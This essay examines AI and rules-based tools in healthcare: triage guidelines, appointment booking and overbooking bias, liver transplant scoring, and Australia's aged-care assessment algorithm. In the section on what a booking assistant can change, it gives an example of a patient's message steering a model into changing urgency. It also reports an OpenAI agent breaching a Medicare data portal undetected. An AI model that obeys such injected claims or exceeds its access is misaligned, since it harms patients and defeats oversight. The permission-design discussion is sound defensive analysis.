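Telephone nurses in many services do not judge urgency from scratch. They choose a guideline for the patient's main complaint and go through its questions, starting with those that would mean an ambulance. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system in which a language model carries out this procedure from the note that a nurse writes during a call:

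1. The model picks out the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search narrows 314 guidelines for adults to the most similar ones, and the model selects one of them.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. One asks about vomit that contains blood or looks like coffee grounds, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.
4. Ordinary software arranges the answers from the most urgent disposition to the least, and the first "yes" determines the result.

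Some questions lead to a more suitable guideline, and the system then repeats the last two steps. The model interprets the note but never chooses the disposition. The clinicians who wrote the guideline have already decided how urgent each symptom is.

The researchers tested this on 566 invented cases. Without a guideline, GPT-5.2 chose the right disposition in 47% of them, over-triaged 44% and under-triaged 10%. Within ALLMTS, the same model was right in 95%, over-triaged 2% and under-triaged 4%. When the researchers gave it only the text of the selected guideline and asked for a disposition, it was right in 90%. Most of the improvement came from having the guideline, and a smaller part from following its questions in order.

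The test favoured the system heavily. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test one particular question, and the researchers' employer develops software for that company. ALLMTS was right in only 41% and 58% of cases on two sets of vignettes from other sources. Clinical experts judged that those vignettes left out details needed to apply the guidelines, so a nurse would have had to ask another question. This is a reasonable explanation for the lower scores, but patients also leave out details.

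ALLMTS treats anything the note does not mention as absent. If the nurse forgot to ask about chest pain, the system records that there was none. NHS Pathways instead treats a danger as possible until the answers exclude it, which is safer for a patient typing alone at home. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown, then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

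Despite the weak evidence on accuracy, this design keeps the main advantage of written rules, because every result can be traced to one question and one answer. An auditor can find every case where that answer was wrong, and clinicians can change a threshold by rewriting a question.

### Evidence from real patients

The Boston study of Google's AMIE involved real patients but did not test triage, because the clinic had screened out emergencies beforehand. The study had no comparison group, and all the participants had English as their main language, a single complaint and a computer to type on. Brodeur and colleagues told the supervising physicians to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked them to.

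The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true stoppage rate of up to about 3%. AMIE also wrote a care plan for each patient, which neither the patients nor their clinicians saw. Evaluators who did not know who had written each plan found AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective, which would matter in a public service with long waits for scans.

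Vignettes cannot fill this gap because they fix what the patient says, whereas real patients forget things, misjudge what matters and answer questions that nobody asked. They also cannot show whether a patient understands the advice, follows it or can get an appointment, and their mix of mild and serious cases differs from that of a GP practice. They are still useful for rejecting tools, since a tool that misses clearly described emergencies should not reach patients.

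To find out how many emergencies a tool misses, a service has to follow up patients, including those it told to stay at home. Sexton and colleagues did something similar for NHS 111 by checking which callers went to hospital within a day. Shaw and colleagues find that evidence on AI triage at first contact remains limited and often concerns expected rather than measured benefits. Their evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027, but it relies mainly on interviews, workshops and existing research, so it is unlikely to produce a rate of missed emergencies.

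Small trials will not show reliably how often a tool misses emergencies. If 1% of requests are emergencies, a trial with 1,000 requests will include about ten. A tool that caught all ten could still miss one emergency in four in wider use. To be reasonably confident that the tool misses fewer than 5%, a service would need it to catch about 60 emergencies without a miss, which means following up roughly 6,000 requests. The 200,000 patients in the next stage of the NHS App rollout should easily send that many. NHS England could compare the tool's recommendations with hospital and death records, and publish the results before it offers the tool to everyone in 2028.

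## Booking appointments

An urgency rating helps a patient only once it leads to an appointment. Much of booking is clerical work, such as rescheduling visits, confirming them and sending reminders. Patients book or cancel more than 400,000 GP appointments a month in the NHS App, according to the NHS roadmap for the app. But booking also determines how long a sick person waits, and an assistant can set that wait from the same screen.

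Swapping two patients' appointments is an administrative task only if no clinician would object. If both patients are booked for routine blood pressure checks, one on Tuesday and one on Friday, no doctor would mind, so software can arrange the swap. A doctor would object if the Tuesday patient had found blood in his urine and the Friday patient wanted a travel vaccine. Whoever arranges that swap has made a clinical decision, even if they only meant to organise the schedule.

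Whether rescheduling is purely clerical depends on the patient as well as the appointment. Moving a blood test by a week is clerical for most people, but not for someone who has just started a drug that can damage the liver. Repeated changes also matter, because a clinician who would accept one week's delay might not accept four in a row. A service should therefore compare each new date with the one the clinician originally wanted.

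### Smart Triage

Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, rates how urgent a patient's request is and lets her book immediately. She searches for her symptom and picks her answers from fixed options. According to the company's information pack for GP practices (Rapid Health, 2025), the software checks these answers against rules for "red and amber flags", which are signs of possibly serious illness, and assigns the request an urgency category. If the practice allows it, she then chooses a slot that suits the category. Requests that do not qualify for a slot go to an inbox for clinicians to follow up. A practice can also check the notes of patients who have booked for themselves.

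Smart Triage is a rules-based algorithm with no machine learning, according to Suwar's *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (2024). The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that supports new products, however, calls it "fully autonomous" and "AI-powered". The product was still being assessed as a Class IIb medical device, one of the higher-risk classes, when Rapid Health wrote *Smart Triage*, its listing on a government purchasing site.

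The company controls the clinical rules, and each practice decides which appointments an urgency category leads to. The practice's choices do not alter the clinical assessment, according to Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), but they can change how long patients wait. If a manager links the middle category to slots within ten days instead of three, patients in it may wait a week longer with the same rating.

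Digital Health reports that more than 200 practices and local networks of practices use Smart Triage, covering about three million patients. The company began adding it to the NHS App in early 2026. The headline figure of a million patients includes everyone who can book this way in the app, whether or not they have done so.

An independent evaluation covered only one practice, the Groves Medical Centre in south-west London. The consultancy Unity Insights studied it with NHS funding between October 2023 and February 2024. The table gives the main results from *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) and patient satisfaction from Suwar's account of the same practice.

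| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an appointment booked in advance | 11 days | 3 days |
| Patients given a same-day appointment | 62% | 19% |
| Requests that began with a phone call | 88% | 18% |
| Patient satisfaction | 93% | 89% |

The practice also received 47% fewer calls at peak hours and delivered 8% more consultations a day, even though it had lengthened each one from 10 minutes to 15. These are impressive results for one winter, but the drop from 11 days to three excludes patients who used to be seen the same day. If the shares in the table cover all appointments, the average wait for all patients fell from about 4.2 days to 2.4, which is a cut of roughly 40%, not the advertised 73%.

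It also means about 43 in every 100 patients lost a same-day appointment and waited around three days. Most of them probably didn't need to be seen that day, and had asked because they could only get an appointment by asking in the morning. Figures on waits and phone calls cannot show whether a doctor would have objected to any of these delays, because that depends on how accurate the urgency ratings are.

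Other figures come from the company and its customers. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* lists a 26% rise in clinicians' satisfaction and 33% more positive patient feedback alongside the evaluation's results, so they are easy to mistake for independent findings. Digital Health attributes both figures to the chief medical officer of GP at Hand, a practice that Babylon once offered and that is now a Rapid Health customer. Patients at the Groves were slightly less satisfied than before.

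The software allocated 91% of appointments at the Groves without any help from staff, so its rules in effect made those decisions. Wilmslow Health Centre, in north-west England, divides the work differently. *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), from the BMA, the doctors' trade union, describes how the on-call GP there rates each request red for the same session, amber for one or two weeks, or green for the next routine slot. A booking link is used only after the GP has rated the request. The doctor decides how long the patient waits, and the software does the clerical work. This takes a GP's time on every request, time that Smart Triage saves.

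### Overbooking

*Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reports that patients miss about 23% of appointments on average in studies from around the world. Some clinics respond by overbooking, as airlines do, and give two people the same slot. They choose the pair using a statistical predictor based on facts such as past attendance and how far ahead each patient booked.

Suppose patients in one group have a 40% predicted chance of missing an appointment, and patients in another have a 10% chance. If attendance is independent, two patients from the first group booked into the same slot will both turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 81% for two patients from the second group (0.9 × 0.9). A system designed to avoid two patients arriving for the same slot will therefore overbook the first group.

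The clinic wastes less time, but all the double bookings fall on the first group. A woman in that group who arrives on time has a 60% chance of finding that someone else has her slot, while a woman in the second group has no such risk because the system doesn't double-book her slot. No clinician would object to swapping two equally ill women, so the swap test does not detect this harm. A service also has to check whether the same people keep getting the worse slots.

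*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect using data from a large American specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. The leading scheduling methods of the time made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The predictions of missed appointments were broadly accurate. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains that people on low incomes miss more appointments, and that Black Americans are more likely to have low incomes.

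The disparity came from how the system used the predictions. It searched for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime, regardless of who waited. Samorani and colleagues changed the goal to minimising the wait of whichever racial group would wait longest. This removed the gap and kept the weighted sum similar. The methods they tried that ignored race could not do both.

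Human schedulers have also treated patients unequally. *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* found that when callers posed as patients, staff gave Black and Hispanic callers later appointments on average than white callers.

Predictions can also be poor. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of a model from Epic, an American supplier of medical-record software, on 92,457 patients in Texas. More than 142 healthcare organisations use Epic's model. When a patient who missed an appointment was compared with one who attended, the model gave the higher risk to the one who missed it only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It also overstated the risk for patients it rated as high-risk. This matters a great deal for overbooking, because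 if two patients booked into the same slot each have a predicted risk of 40% but a true risk of 25%, both will turn up 56% of the time, not 36%.

### Reminders and transport

Clinics can use the same predictions to help patients attend. In a trial in Cleveland that Case Western Reserve University (2023) describes, staff phoned patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. Flagel reports that patients in the group that got calls missed 33% of appointments, against 36% in the other group. Among Black patients, the figures were 36% and 42%. The calls narrowed the gap in attendance, whereas using the same predictions to double-book slots would have put more Black patients in those slots.

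Flagel also cites a review in which targeted phone calls cut missed appointments by a median of 39% across three trials, and targeted texts cut them by 9% in one very large trial. The evidence that overbooking had any effect was of very low certainty. No study had compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everyone, so predicting which patients are high-risk may add little where reminders are cheap.

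More recent results are mixed. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (*From prediction to practice*, 2026) randomly assigned high-risk patients at a Zurich hospital to receive a reminder call before an MRI scan or no call. The two groups missed almost the same share of appointments, 21.9% and 22.0%. Staff phoned 274 patients, but only 158 answered. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't, but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway.

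An English hospital trust tried calls that also offered practical help, such as transport or an interpreter. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, found that three of nine services significantly reduced missed appointments in the first phase, and one of four in the second. The three services that improved in the first phase were all running other measures to reduce missed appointments at the same time. Staff often lacked the time or training to make the calls, and phoned only 3% to 39% of the patients they could have called, depending on the service.

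The University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed appointments. The most common reason, at 22%, was that they had not known they had one. The university's automated calls let patients at high risk of missing an appointment confirm, cancel or reschedule, which is work an assistant could take on. If the prediction of risk is wrong, the patient gets an unnecessary phone call, which is much better than a wasted morning in a waiting room.

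Calls cannot help a patient who has no way to get to the appointment. There is less evidence on transport than on calls, but a clinic can offer transport without predicting who will miss an appointment. A Yorkshire trial, described in *Evaluating the effectiveness and acceptability of free door-to-door transport*, offers a free taxi to every woman invited for breast screening at the participating practices.

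### What the assistant can change

An assistant has to write to the service's records to make or move a booking. Its developers could instruct it never to change a patient's urgency, but an instruction is part of the text that shapes a language model's output, and other text can outweigh it. If a patient writes "the doctor said to mark this as urgent", the model may treat this as an order. Developers could also give the assistant an account without permission to change the urgency field, so that the records system rejects the change whatever the model produces.

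In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Permissions can have flaws, so a service should pay people to try to bypass them before patients use the system.

Blocking the urgency field is not enough, because an assistant that can change the appointment time can still make an urgent patient wait. The records need a "see by" date, set by a clinician or by rules that clinicians have approved. The assistant can read this date but not change it, and the system refuses any later slot unless a member of staff overrides it. A sensible set of permissions might look like this:

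| Item in the record | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Reminder preferences, need for an interpreter | Change them when the patient asks |
| Appointment time | Change it, up to the "see by" date |
| Urgency category and "see by" date | Read them only |
| Cancellation | Record it when the patient asks, with an alert to staff if the case is urgent |
| Closing a request for care | Nothing; staff do this |

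The assistant should have its own account, so that staff can tell its changes from a receptionist's in the log. A cap on changes per hour would stop a fault from emptying a clinic's diary overnight. Rapid Health already limits its administrators to the access they need and logs what they do. Similar controls should apply to the practice manager who links urgency categories to appointments, since one edit can change the wait for every patient in a category.

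Smart Triage sets the urgency category itself, so it needs more access than this table allows. A service may reasonably allow this access for fixed rules that clinicians have tested. If the service later adds a language model to talk to patients, the model should pass their answers to the rules and not have permission to write the result.

### Patients who cannot use an app

Some patients have no smartphone or email address, and others cannot manage the form. Shaw and colleagues mention forms that time out or contain illogical questions, and patients whose eyesight or hands make typing difficult. They also describe concern about a "digital inverse care law", in which digital access widens the gap between patients who are confident with technology and those who are not. Smart Triage takes medical requests only from people aged 16 or over, and each practice decides whether patients with no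 email address on record may book for themselves.

When patients cannot complete the form, staff usually fill it in for them. At Wilmslow, these patients phone the practice, and a care navigator (a receptionist who directs patients to services) goes through the same questions with them. The NHS Innovation Accelerator says patients can also use Smart Triage by phone or in person. At the Groves, almost one in five requests still began with a phone call after the software was introduced.

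Callers also need a fair share of the appointments. Suppose a practice releases 40 slots at midnight and its phones open at 8 a.m. If app users have taken 35 by then, everyone who phones competes for the remaining five, even though nobody chose to put callers last. The practice could reserve slots for people who phone or come to the desk, in proportion to the requests they usually make at each level of urgency. It should then check whether equally urgent patients wait longer by one route than another. It cannot rely on published research instead, because Alamoudi, a researcher at the University of Manchester, finds almost no safety data on AI triage in general practice that compares groups of patients.

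Staff who fill in the form also need to be able to override the software. A receptionist may hear a caller gasping between words, or see that a man at the desk has turned grey, when the form covers neither. She should be able to fetch a clinician at once, whatever category the software has assigned. Fewer phone calls at 8 a.m. should give her more time to notice such signs, provided the practice does not cut her hours to pay for the software.

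## Ranking patients by clinical priority

A "see by" date protects patients only if there are enough appointments to meet every date. When a hospital has too few operating slots or donated organs, someone has to rank the patients. Any ranking combines a prediction about who will get worse with a value judgement about whose loss counts most, and better data cannot settle that judgement even if it improves the prediction.

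### Three patients and one operation

Suppose three patients are waiting for the same operation, and the hospital can do only one this month. Each may deteriorate while waiting and so lose some years of life. Multiplying a patient's risk of deteriorating in the next month by the years they would lose gives the expected loss from waiting another month.

| Patient | Time waited | Monthly risk of deterioration | Years of life at stake | Expected years lost per month |
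|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 weeks | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 weeks | 8% | 3 | 0.24 |
| C | 20 weeks | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |

Ranking patients A, B and C by time waited gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by risk gives B, C, A, and ranking by expected years lost gives C, B, A. Each patient comes first under one rule, although nobody disputes the facts.

Each rule has some merit. Ranking by time waited treats everyone's wait as equally important and is easy for patients to understand, but it puts B last despite the highest risk. Ranking by risk helps whoever is in most danger, even if the operation would give that person little extra life. Ranking by expected years lost tends to save the most life overall, but it counts against people who have fewer years left because of age or another illness.

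New evidence can change the order under a given rule. For example, if B's monthly risk turned out to be 20%, B's expected loss would be 0.60 years and B would move ahead of C. But studies of deterioration can't show whether A's 40 weeks should count.

A hospital that wants to count both waiting and expected loss must decide how much weight to give each week of waiting. Suppose it adds a credit to each patient's expected loss for every week they have waited. Whoever sets the credit decides who has the operation, because the order of patients depends on its size. If the credit is less than about a day and a half of life per week waited, the order stays C, B, A. Above that, A moves ahead of B, and above about a week of life, A also moves ahead of C.

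Urgency categories involve the same trade-off less visibly. Australian public hospitals put patients waiting for planned surgery into three categories, with recommended limits of 30, 90 and 365 days, and generally treat patients within a category in the order they joined the list. If a surgeon puts B in the most urgent category and the other two together in a lower one, the order becomes B, A, C. A goes ahead of C because A has waited longer, although C stands to lose five times as much. The surgeon assigned the patients to categories, but the officials who defined the categories decided how large a difference between two patients could be ignored.

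### Predicting cost instead of need

A service can also make a value judgement by accident when it chooses what to predict. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm used the predicted cost of patients' care as a measure of how much help they needed. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors had a say in whether their patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles did.

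The algorithm scored patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. It used no information about race, predicted cost accurately for every group and broke no rule, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because health systems had spent less on them. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) puts the spending gap at about $1,800 a year between Black and white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to unequal access to care. They calculated that without the disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving extra help, instead of 17.7%.

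More data on spending would only have made the algorithm better at predicting cost rather than need. Someone had to notice that the two were different and that the difference mainly disadvantaged one group. A health service can check for this problem by comparing how ill patients with the same score are, using a measure that the score does not already contain. Asking doctors about borderline patients is not a substitute, because a sick patient whose past care cost little may score too low to count as borderline.

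### Who gets a liver

The United Kingdom's liver waiting list is an example of a public service deliberately choosing how to rank patients. About 700 people were on the list in 2023, and 69 had died waiting the year before, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to need.

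NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how the rule for allocating livers changed. In November 2013 the organisation, which runs organ donation in the UK, set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group considered three rules. One based on need would put the sickest patients first, one based on utility would favour those likely to live longest after a transplant, and one based on benefit would favour those whose lives the transplant would extend most. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains to patients that the three cannot be given equal weight because each would select a different person. The working group recommended the rule based on benefit.

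The resulting formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, applies to livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total. For each liver, software predicts how long every suitable patient would survive with it and without any transplant, and ranks patients by the difference. The predictions use 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor. Most countries rank patients by urgency alone, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The centre treating the top patient has 45 minutes to accept or decline the liver, but cannot give it to a different patient.

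Other rules apply to some patients. Those who will die very soon without a transplant go first. People with certain less common conditions, called variant syndromes, are ranked by how long they have waited. The scheme draws lots to decide which livers go to this group, so that it doesn't have to compare their weeks of waiting with other patients' years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, records that of 4,910 livers, the software assigned 90% to the benefit ranking and 10% at random to the variant syndromes. The choice of 10% is also a value judgement.

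### The five-year limit

The UK's liver transplant matching score favoured older patients over younger ones, although a score that rewards extra years of life should do the reverse. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the prediction period. The designers had good survival data for only five years, so the score ignores any life gained after that.

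Suppose that without a transplant, a 30-year-old would survive for 2.5 of the next five years and a 62-year-old for only one. With a transplant, each would survive for about 4.5, which Narayanan and colleagues give as typical for most groups. The younger patient gains 2 years and the older patient 3.5, so the older patient gets the liver. If the transplant would let the younger patient live another 35 years and the older patient 15, a score that counted years gained over a lifetime would rank the younger patient first.

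The same limit would affect the three patients waiting for an operation. If at most five years are counted, C's expected loss falls from 0.50 to 0.25, barely above B's 0.24. With a limit of four years, B would come first.

Because predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for most patients, the score mainly measures who would die soonest without one. So although the service chose the rule to rank patients by benefit, it works much like a rule based on need. BBC News reported in 2023 that before the score came in, patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than those over 60, and that the gap had since grown to 156 days. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by liver charities, cites research by Attia and colleagues which found that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients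 with severe disease.

NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse, Olive McGowan, defended the system to the BBC, saying it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. By that reasoning, younger patients' longer waits are not an error, because these patients are more likely to survive them. But the working group's instructions also called for the longest possible survival, and the two aims can conflict. The five-year limit largely resolved that conflict in favour of preventing early deaths, and did so only because of the available data. In 2015, three years before the score came into use, a patient group had warned that the limit would undervalue younger people's lives.

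The scheme's treatment of cancer was a plainer mistake. The software predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. During the first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. The designers had fitted separate formulas to patients with and without cancer, so the problem was not obvious from either formula alone. Researchers exposed it by running simulated patients through both. Any service can run a similar test before it uses a ranking, by changing one fact about an invented patient and asking a clinician whether the change in rank makes sense.

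### Results and revisions

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, without reducing survival after transplants. The longer-term results are less impressive. In the ninety-month review, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Within two years of joining, the figures were 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before.

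The scheme may well have saved lives, but these comparisons cannot show whether the score was responsible. The UK moved from regional to national offers at the same time as it introduced the score, which could have helped very sick patients even under the old ranking. The pandemic also disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021.

The service updated the scheme's formulas in October 2022 to correct the problem with cancer, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in hospital. By October 2024 it had also given priority to people whose long-term liver disease suddenly causes other organs to fail (British Liver Trust, 2024). Many of these patients are young adults, and 70% used to die within 28 days.

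A wider review proposed replacing the benefit score. PSC Support's *NLOS* describes the review's September 2025 draft recommendations and the charity's response. The new score would measure need, including quality of life and more clinical facts, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor. Patients could calculate their scores and appeal against their priority. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, so its members have a strong interest in the outcome. The charity strongly supported these changes but objected that some adjustments agreed years earlier had still not been made.

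In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move into implementation. The new score will still have to favour some patients over others. Giving more weight to quality of life may help a young person who has spent years exhausted and in pain, but the liver that person receives might otherwise have gone to someone with weeks to live. The review found that better tools for measuring quality of life were lacking, but such tools would not settle how much quality of life should count.

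### Why use a score at all

Leaving the ranking to doctors instead of the liver score also has problems, because doctors disagree with each other and their reasons are harder to examine. If specialists ranking a waiting list disagree even a fraction as much as NHS 111 clinicians do about how urgent callers' needs are, a patient's place on the list depends partly on which specialist she sees.

Until 2002, the United States allocated livers using a score that combined test results with doctors' subjective assessments, according to *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation*. The replacement, MELD, relied on three blood measurements, so two patients with the same results got the same score wherever they were treated.

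Narayanan and colleagues criticize the British formula but think that writing down the criteria can be useful because people can then debate them. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, joined the liver transplant list in 2021. She discovered only by accident that a score would decide her priority, and officials repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She then found a web app, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, that showed her how much her age counted against her. If a doctor had privately decided that younger patients could wait, she would have had no comparable way to examine that decision.

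This is a strong argument for explicit scores, but being able to inspect a score does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. The 2015 warning about the five-year limit led to no change for years, and a fix may not work when it comes. In 2023 the United States added the patient's sex and another blood measurement to MELD, partly because women had poorer access to transplants. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (2026) finds that this did not narrow the gap in survival on the waiting list, and that policy may also need to address disadvantages outside the score. Researchers could still measure the failure because they knew what had changed and when.

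### Choosing the rule and choosing the patient

People can control a ranking by setting its rule or by choosing the patient in each case. The UK uses both methods to allocate donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group sets the rule for livers from donors who died of a brain injury. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

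When people choose the rule, patients with the same recorded facts get the same rank, even if one has a more persuasive doctor. The public can also debate the criteria before they affect anyone in particular. When a doctor chooses the patient, she can consider facts the rule omits, such as an unusual combination of illnesses or an itch so severe that the patient cannot sleep. PSC Support calls the centres' discretion a lifeline for some of its members, because it lets doctors make up for these patients' disadvantage under the national score. It also carries a risk, since livers from donors whose hearts had stopped are about twice as likely to fail.

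Neither kind of control can replace the other, because a committee that chooses only the rule may never meet the patients the rule serves badly, and a doctor who chooses only the patient does not see who drops down the list as a result. If A's surgeon persuades the hospital to operate on A first, C waits longer without having taken part in the discussion.

A rule that people chose also can't protect patients unless the software applies it. In September 2019, an update to the UK's kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared on the list for named offers, though nobody had decided to alter those patients' priority. Staff removed it eight days later.

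A sensible service would publish the rule and its weights, name the people responsible for them, and let clinicians request exceptions in writing. Someone who is not treating the patient should decide each request, so that exceptions do not simply go to patients with the most determined doctors. The service should also count the exceptions. If many concern the same illness, the rule probably needs changing, because otherwise patients with that illness whose doctors never request an exception will remain at a disadvantage.

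A hospital that asks a language model to rank its waiting list without giving it a rule leaves both choices to the model. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested ordered cases well by risk but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Poor calibration matters little if the hospital ranks by risk alone, but it can change the ranking if the hospital multiplies risk by years of life. If a model estimated the monthly risks of A, B and C at 2%, 40% and 10%, their order by risk would still be right. But B's expected loss would be 1.2 years and C's only 1.0, so B would wrongly move ahead of C.

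Telling the model which values to apply helps, but not always enough. In the same tests, the Claude models moved in the right direction but less far than instructed. How staff phrase the question may also matter. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compares the probabilities models give in medical allocation after making a recommendation with their answers to a fresh question, and finds that the setup affects their behaviour. A patient's place on a waiting list should not depend on whether the model has just recommended someone else.

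As with triage guidelines, an assistant could more safely collect the facts from referral letters for staff to check, and ordinary software could apply the published weights. Patient A could then see which facts and weights had put Patient C first, and complain about the weights to the people who set them.

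## Deciding who is entitled to care

Patients A, B and C would all have had the operation eventually, but other decisions determine whether a person gets care at all, or how much. The 74-year-old woman with the bad hip faces one of these when she comes home from hospital and needs help washing. If she needs six hours of help a week and the service pays for three, this is an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, delays or reduces care, even though the service probably calls it an approval in its letter to her.

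In Australia, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) now largely determines which older people are entitled to care at home. It is a rules-based algorithm, not a language model, so the unpredictability of newer AI does not explain the complaints about it.

### From an interview to a funding level

In February 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended that Australia merge its separate aged care programmes into one, with a single assessment process. The programme for care at home, called Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025. Someone who wants to join it goes through these steps:

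1. An assessor interviews the person and fills in a structured digital questionnaire. It covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*.
2. Where the answers call for it, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 standard clinical scales.
3. One algorithm converts the recorded answers into a classification, which sets the level of funding. There are eight levels for continuing care, worth between about A$11,000 and A$78,000 a year when the programme began.
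4. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the funding.
5. An official called an assessment delegate issues the decision.

Different algorithms set the level of funding and the priority, so either can be wrong on its own. A man may be given the right level and still wait months too long for the money.

According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the delegate decides the classification under the Aged Care Act but must follow the method that the rules prescribe, which for home care is the algorithm. The algorithm therefore determines the outcome, although the delegate formally makes the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who accepts every proposal still has the power to overrule one, but the delegate has no power to overrule the algorithm.

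Suppose an 83-year-old widow tells her assessor that she cooks and showers without help. The assessor notices a scorched saucepan and a shower full of boxes, asks more questions, and records that the widow needs help with both. Under the department's guidance, assessors should use their clinical judgement in this way. The assessment result is level 3, but the assessor is convinced the widow will not cope on less than level 4. The disagreement could have any of four causes.

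| Cause of the disagreement | Would a new assessment fix it? | Would an override fix it? | Would new rules fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is wrong | Yes, if the next assessor notices | Yes | No |
| No question covers the fact that matters | No | Yes, for her | Yes, for everyone like her |
| The rules give a fact too little weight | No | Yes, for her | Yes, for everyone like her |
| The assessor is mistaken and level 3 is right | Nothing needs fixing | It would create an error | Nothing needs fixing |

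Without an override, the widow has a quick remedy only for a wrong answer. If the rules are at fault, she has to wait for the department to rewrite them, and at 83 she may die before it does.

An assessor who cannot change the result, but knows roughly which answers lead to level 4, may be tempted to exaggerate the widow's difficulties so that she is placed at that level. The department says it monitors the algorithm's results so that it can refine the rules. If assessors were exaggerating, the department would be refining the rules with false data, and the tool would look more accurate than it was.

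### How assessors lost the override

The department published its new assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home (SaH) began. Under the manual, assessors could override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The department instructed them not to use the override to change a person's ongoing home-care level, "eg. SaH 3 to SaH 4".

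The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, released in May 2024. Senator David Pocock asked the department what assessors were for if they could not overrule the algorithm and it did not use their written observations, and the inquiry heard that they were there to run the algorithm.

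This surprised people who had worked on the tool. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, says assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, considers the final system a betrayal of what the group intended.

The department points out that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, which came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Its review gives little support to removing the override. Taylor Fry judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments, not one that would set funding directly. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's money. Its remit did not cover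 whether the system could replace a human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely on its opinion without validating the data further.

Taylor Fry also understood that substantial testing would help determine how far a person should keep the final say. The department has since cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. But the government decided to remove the override before that financial year began in July 2024, so those assessments cannot have informed the decision.

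A large trial can also include few people with a particular problem. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, which is fewer than about 660 people for each scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using those scales. That explanation is reasonable, but there is still less data for setting the rules on those conditions, and even less for people who have two of them. An assessor's judgement would be most useful for these unusual patients.

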